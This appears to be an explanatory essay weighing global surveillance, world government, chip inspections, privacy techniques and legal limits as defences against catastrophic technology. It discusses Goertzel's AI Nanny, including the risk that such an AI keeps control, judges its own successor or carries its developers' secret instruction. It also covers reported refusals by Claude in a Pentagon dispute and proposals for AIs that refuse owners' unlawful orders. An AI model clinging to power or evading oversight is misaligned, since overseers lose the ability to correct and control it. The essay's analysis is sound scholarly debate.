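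Some of the dangers Bostrom describes, such as a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first, come from states and call for stronger global government. Cheap bombs call for policing, because threats of punishment would not deter the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each of them attacked a city and the police stopped 99% of the attacks, more than 80 would still succeed. Bostrom guesses that halving the number of such people would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because with some technologies a single attacker could cause a catastrophe.

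### The freedom tag

To show what preventing such attacks might take, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer through the tag or send a drone or the police. People may remove the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them.

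This system would need few staff. If the software raised one false alarm per wearer per year, eight billion wearers would generate about 22 million alarms a day. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them would take about 460,000 officers working eight-hour shifts, or one for every 17,500 people, compared with the Stasi's one full-time employee for every 176. The system would need about as many staff per person as the Stasi if each wearer set off a false alarm every three or four days. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to around $140 per person per year.

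Bostrom does not recommend building a system of total surveillance. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of total surveillance because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to conclude that he thinks they are weak. He argues that the possibility of a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, gives people one more reason to favour strong policing and global government, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for people who work in certain laboratories.

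Bostrom argues that a worldwide surveillance system would have to exist before anybody needed it. The system would take many years to build, while instructions for making a new weapon might appear on a blog with only hours or days of warning. He considers building one and leaving it largely unused, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests reducing the danger by requiring several independent bodies to approve each use. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a more reckless one built in a panic. It might, but a panicked government could also order the careful system's operators to drop their precautions, and the cameras would already be in place.

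### A guardian for 200 years

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) suggests protecting humanity with an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of an enormous number of robots. It would help to abolish disease and scarcity, and would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. Its protection would give people time to learn how to bring about the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, without disaster.

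Goertzel's AI Nanny would have to hand over control within 200 years, but to a more intelligent AI rather than back to human government. A later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that holds off the Singularity forever. The *Nanny AI* entry on the website LessWrong adds a third possibility, that the nanny steps down once certain conditions are met.

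Even the nanny with a deadline might not give up control. Its successor would be the kind of technology it exists to prevent, so the designers would have to write an exception, and the nanny would decide whether a particular successor qualified. Goertzel also suggests that people could launch the nanny again if the hard problems remained unsolved after 200 years. If the chance of a relaunch were 90% after each 200-year term, the nanny would rule for 2,000 years on average.

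Goertzel thinks that the nanny would not cling to power, because greed is a human trait and an AI built to keep its goals has no reason to change them. This is a fair answer to one worry, but it makes another worse, because a machine that reliably kept its goals would also keep a badly worded one. He would also give it the goal of listening to thoughtful people who said it had misunderstood its instructions, but he concedes that it could misunderstand that goal too. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

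The researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object that making a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems of making a safe superintelligence. If they are right, the nanny would save little time. Goertzel thinks it is much easier to keep the goals of a mildly superhuman machine fixed than to do the same for a machine that keeps rewriting itself. Nobody has built either machine, so the disagreement remains open.

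The nanny's developers might also secretly instruct it to obey them. Goertzel says they would have good reason not to, because others might suspect they had done so and torture them for the password. His reply shows how valuable control of the nanny would be. He would prefer an open, international project.

### Caplan's warning and Tabarrok's criticism

Caplan advises distrusting urgent solutions. In a passage he quotes on Econlib, he says one lesson of totalitarian history is that "moderation and inaction are underrated". He argues that countries that did nothing about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich anyway, while those that waged total war on it often starved. He fears that exaggerated warnings of doom will persuade countries to unite under one government, which will then become totalitarian.

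One reader replied that people worried about asteroids were asking for telescopes and computers costing a few tens of millions of dollars, not a world government. This is a good answer for most dangers, but not for Bostrom's cheap bombs, which telescopes could not detect.

By Caplan's estimates, a single world state would add about 25 percentage points to the chance of a thousand-year tyranny. If tyranny and catastrophe were equally bad, unification would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by at least as much over the same period. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century alone at one in six. Someone who accepted both figures could favour a world government, provided it would remove most of the danger. 80,000 Hours says it isn't sure how to trade off these risks.

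In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, Tabarrok doubts that a world government would make people safer. To protect humanity it would first have to stay in power, so it would crush dissent and hold back any new industry that might produce a rival. It would need nuclear weapons and powerful AI to enforce its rule, two of the technologies it is supposed to control. Tabarrok also notes that states caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold of killing 15% of humanity, such as the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than 10%. And a government that can solve a problem may choose not to, just as many governments that could tax carbon subsidise fuel instead.

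Tabarrok would rely on faster progress, because new technology often protects against the dangers of older technology. Vaccines and protective equipment, for example, reduce the danger from an engineered disease without surveillance. The weakness of this plan is that defenses take time to develop. The public received the first Covid vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, and that was unusually fast. Bostrom thinks attackers might keep the advantage permanently with some technologies.

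A commenter who defended Bostrom called Tabarrok's points reasonable but said they were not really a disagreement, because technologies of this kind would make something like mass surveillance necessary. Tabarrok answered that Bostrom explicitly advocates it, and quoted the paper's summary, which says that a general defence would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. The commenter seems right about what Bostrom recommends, because Bostrom can say what a general defence would need without saying that people should build it. But Tabarrok's main objection still holds, because a surveillance state that created more danger than it removed would be a bad defence even in a vulnerable world. *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018) is also sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

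The proposals differ most in how easily people could reverse them if they turned out to be a mistake:

| Measure | What it could prevent | Who could capture it | Could people reverse a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom tags for everyone | Attacks by individuals and small groups | Whoever controls the government or the monitoring stations | Only while officers and courts can still refuse orders |
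| AI Nanny | Most dangerous uses of technology | Its developers, through a secret instruction | Probably not |
| World government | Wars and arms races | A party or faction that takes it over from inside | With difficulty, as no outside country could help |
| Inspection of AI chips and data centres | Large secret AI projects | The inspecting states, or the chipmakers | Yes, if countries can leave the agreement |
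| Screening of orders for DNA | Some engineered diseases | Officials who want to favour their own laboratories | Yes, by changing the law |
| Vaccines and air filters | Much of the harm from a disease | Hardly anyone | Yes |

### Watching things instead of people

Like Bostrom, Christiano (2018) fears in *Surveil things, not people* that one person's share of the world's resources might one day be enough to destroy the world. He would divide technology into "light" and "heavy". People could use light technology, roughly what an individual could easily buy in 2017, without being watched. Conversations at home would also stay private, because talking alone cannot destroy a city. People could own heavy technology too, but it would have to be constantly monitored and kept where no small group could use it alone.

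Nuclear inspectors already work this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency tracks uranium and plutonium and puts seals and cameras in nuclear plants, but it does not monitor physicists' private lives. Inspectors can still miss secret work. In the 1980s they visited the sites that Iraq had declared while the government secretly worked on enriching uranium elsewhere, and they discovered the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991.

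For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that most laboratories would not need their own machines. The companies could check each order against the genes of known pathogens. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had rebuilt the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, using pieces of DNA bought from a company. Screening would be harder to evade if every supplier did it, but it can't detect dangerous sequences that are missing from the list of known pathogens.

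AI is easier to monitor, at least for now, because training the most advanced models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that such chips should save occasional snapshots of the model they are training. Their owners would declare what they had trained, and inspectors would check that the snapshots on a random sample of chips matched. If a fraction $f$ of the chips had taken part in a forbidden project, a sample of $n$ chips would include at least one of them with probability

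$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

If a country with a million chips secretly used 10,000 of them, or 1%, an inspector who examined a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10,000. But the sample can include only chips the inspector knows about, which was the difficulty in Iraq.

### When inspections would reach people's homes

In 2026 the heads of leading AI companies began to call for slower development. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on pace, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Evaluators can see only what a company does with the computers it shows them. Rival countries would also need inspections like those Shavit proposes to know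 that nobody was training a model in a hidden data centre.

Inspections could stay inside data centres only as long as a dangerous project needed many chips. If 100 were enough, the inspector in the example would have to examine 30,000 chips instead of 300 for the same 95% chance of catching the project. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had been halving the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, though with a wide margin of error. If that continued, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in under seven years and about three after ten years.

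The trend could slow down, and defences could improve before then. But governments determined to keep a particular ability out of everyone's hands would have to extend monitoring from data centres to offices and eventually to homes. A commenter on the forum post *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* says developers are learning to train models on machines linked over the internet. If they succeed, watching data centres will not be enough, and the commenter expects monitoring to become more invasive in response. A finished model is even harder to control, because people can copy it and run it on much less hardware than was needed to train it.

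Monitoring chips could plausibly support a pause of several years, but it would be a poor way to suppress a technology permanently. An agreement could bar inspectors from examining anything below a set size, and require a new vote to lower that threshold. The governments that signed it could remove this protection, and would be most tempted to do so just after an accident.

### Searching without collecting everything

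Garfinkel (2018) argues in *The future of surveillance* that monitoring need not reveal as much as it does now. A police officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb sees everything else in it. With a perfectly accurate sniffer dog, the officer would learn only whether there was a bomb, and the bag's owner could hear whether the dog barked.

A technique called secure multiparty computation does something similar with data. It lets several organisations calculate a result together without showing one another their records. If three companies want to add up their figures, each splits its own figure into three random-looking parts. A company with 50 might use 81, −47 and 16, keep one part and send one to each of the others. Each company then adds up the parts it holds and announces the total. Those three totals add up to the right answer, but no company learns another's figure.

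Garfinkel gives the example of a thief who robs three banks. The police could once have collected the phone records of tens of thousands of people to find the phone that had been near all three. Researchers showed in 2014 how police could obtain only the names that appear in all three sets. Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agency could use one to prove it had followed an approved search rule without publishing the rule. Garfinkel suggests that similar methods could help countries check an arms agreement without exposing secret designs.

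These methods protect people who do not match a search. The three sets of records could also come from three protest meetings, and the search would then pick out the organisers without affecting anyone else. This might make political surveillance more popular, since most people would lose nothing by it. The protection therefore depends on who chooses the searches, and a government that held the original records could simply stop using the technique.

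### Bans, expiry dates and divided authority

The EU's AI Act has banned several uses of AI since February 2025. It prohibits scoring people on their social behaviour if the score leads to unjustified treatment, and using a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. It also bans reading people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons, and building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet.

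The ban on live face recognition by police in public places has wider exceptions. Where national law permits, police may use it to look for missing people and victims of kidnapping or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, but in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Police can search recorded footage under looser rules, which matters because such searches are one of the main things AI has made easy.

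The European Parliament and a large enough majority of national governments could repeal these bans. A single government could not, but it could describe a programme as national security, which the act does not cover, or act before a court rules. Critics said that Hungary's 2025 law allowing face recognition at banned Pride marches broke the act, but that year's march took place before any European court had ruled on it.

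An expiry date forces a government to ask again for powers it got in an emergency, though the legislature can remove this limit by voting for an extension. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress let investigators demand business records under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which was due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress kept renewing it until March 2020. The National Security Agency used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. An official oversight board reported in 2014 that it could not find one case in which this programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, when the law came up for renewal again. The expiry date therefore did some good, but it took fourteen years and Edward Snowden's disclosures.

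Requiring several bodies to agree makes a system harder to misuse. If any three of five organisations must approve a search, someone who wants to abuse it has to win over three, while an honest search can go ahead even if two refuse. This only works if the bodies are willing to refuse. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that approves intelligence surveillance rejected 11 of about 33,900 applications. Its chief judge said in 2013 that it had recently required substantial changes to about a quarter of them, so the small number of rejections understates its influence. Whoever appoints the members of such bodies can weaken this limit without changing the law.

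### Encryption and defensive technology

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so the company that carries it has nothing readable to hand over. This makes it hard to read everyone's messages, though the company can still record who contacted whom. A government can force companies to weaken this protection. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users its most secure form of cloud storage, after the British government had reportedly ordered the company to provide access. Encryption would not help people who wore freedom tags because, as Bostrom notes, the authorities would not need to break any codes if they could see everything people typed.

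Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in a 2023 essay that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. If an engineered disease could not spread far, a government would have a weaker case for watching everyone who might release one. Buterin's proposal is close to Tabarrok's idea of antidotes, except that Buterin wants to choose which technologies to advance. Governments could ban secure software, but a ruler would gain nothing by banning air filters. Some defences would also help tyrants, since no outside army could invade to remove them.

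In January 2025 Buterin proposed a way to slow AI in an emergency. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new permission every week. One permission would cover all the chips in the world, so the bodies could not shut down some chips while keeping their friends' running. This would limit AI without monitoring anybody. However, chipmakers could remove the limit by leaving out the component that checks the signatures, and so could a state that learned to make its own chips.

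### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

AI could replace the soldiers and officials who sometimes disobey orders, so AI systems might have to refuse orders in their place. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors, proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law, even when their owners tell them to. The paper warns of "AI henchmen" that would commit any crime for their owners if they could get away with it. It considers the danger especially serious in government, where officials often have legal immunity and punishment afterward may come too late.

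A police system of this kind would refuse to search homes without warrants or to arrest people for attending a legal meeting, but it would not protect people from a ruler who could change the law. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. A machine designed to obey the law might have carried out much of what followed. Its designers could tell it to prioritize basic rights, but somebody would have to decide whose interpretation of those rights it should follow.

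The limit would depend on the legislature, the courts and whoever could retrain the system. Independent inspectors could test whether the system still refused unlawful orders. If a government ran the system on its own computers and kept the inspectors out, it could retrain the system to obey such orders.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can set stricter limits on the use of its AI than the law does, but in 2026 the US Defense Department challenged a contractor's right to do so. Anthropic would not let the department use its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses", according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). That standard may permit much mass surveillance. For example, American agencies have bought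 phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant.

In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was unlawful. The law in that case is mainly about adversaries who might sabotage government systems. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that she found the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI.

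On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other law, which covers anyone who could disrupt or manipulate a system. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work that the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but said the law did not require a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, argued that the majority stretched the word "manipulate" too far. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

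The ruling allows the department to remove Claude from its systems and to stop contractors from using it in defence work. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government or make it drop its restrictions. The department has a serious argument, because commanders need to know what their equipment will do. According to PJ Media, the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. Elected governments also have a better claim than a company's managers to decide how a country defends itself.

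But if the government can exclude a supplier for refusing, suppliers will have a strong reason to agree, and those that still refuse will have no influence over what the department does with another company's model. Anthropic or a future owner could also remove the company's restrictions. Congress could set a firmer limit by banning the surveillance itself, whichever company supplied the software, though a later Congress could repeal the ban.
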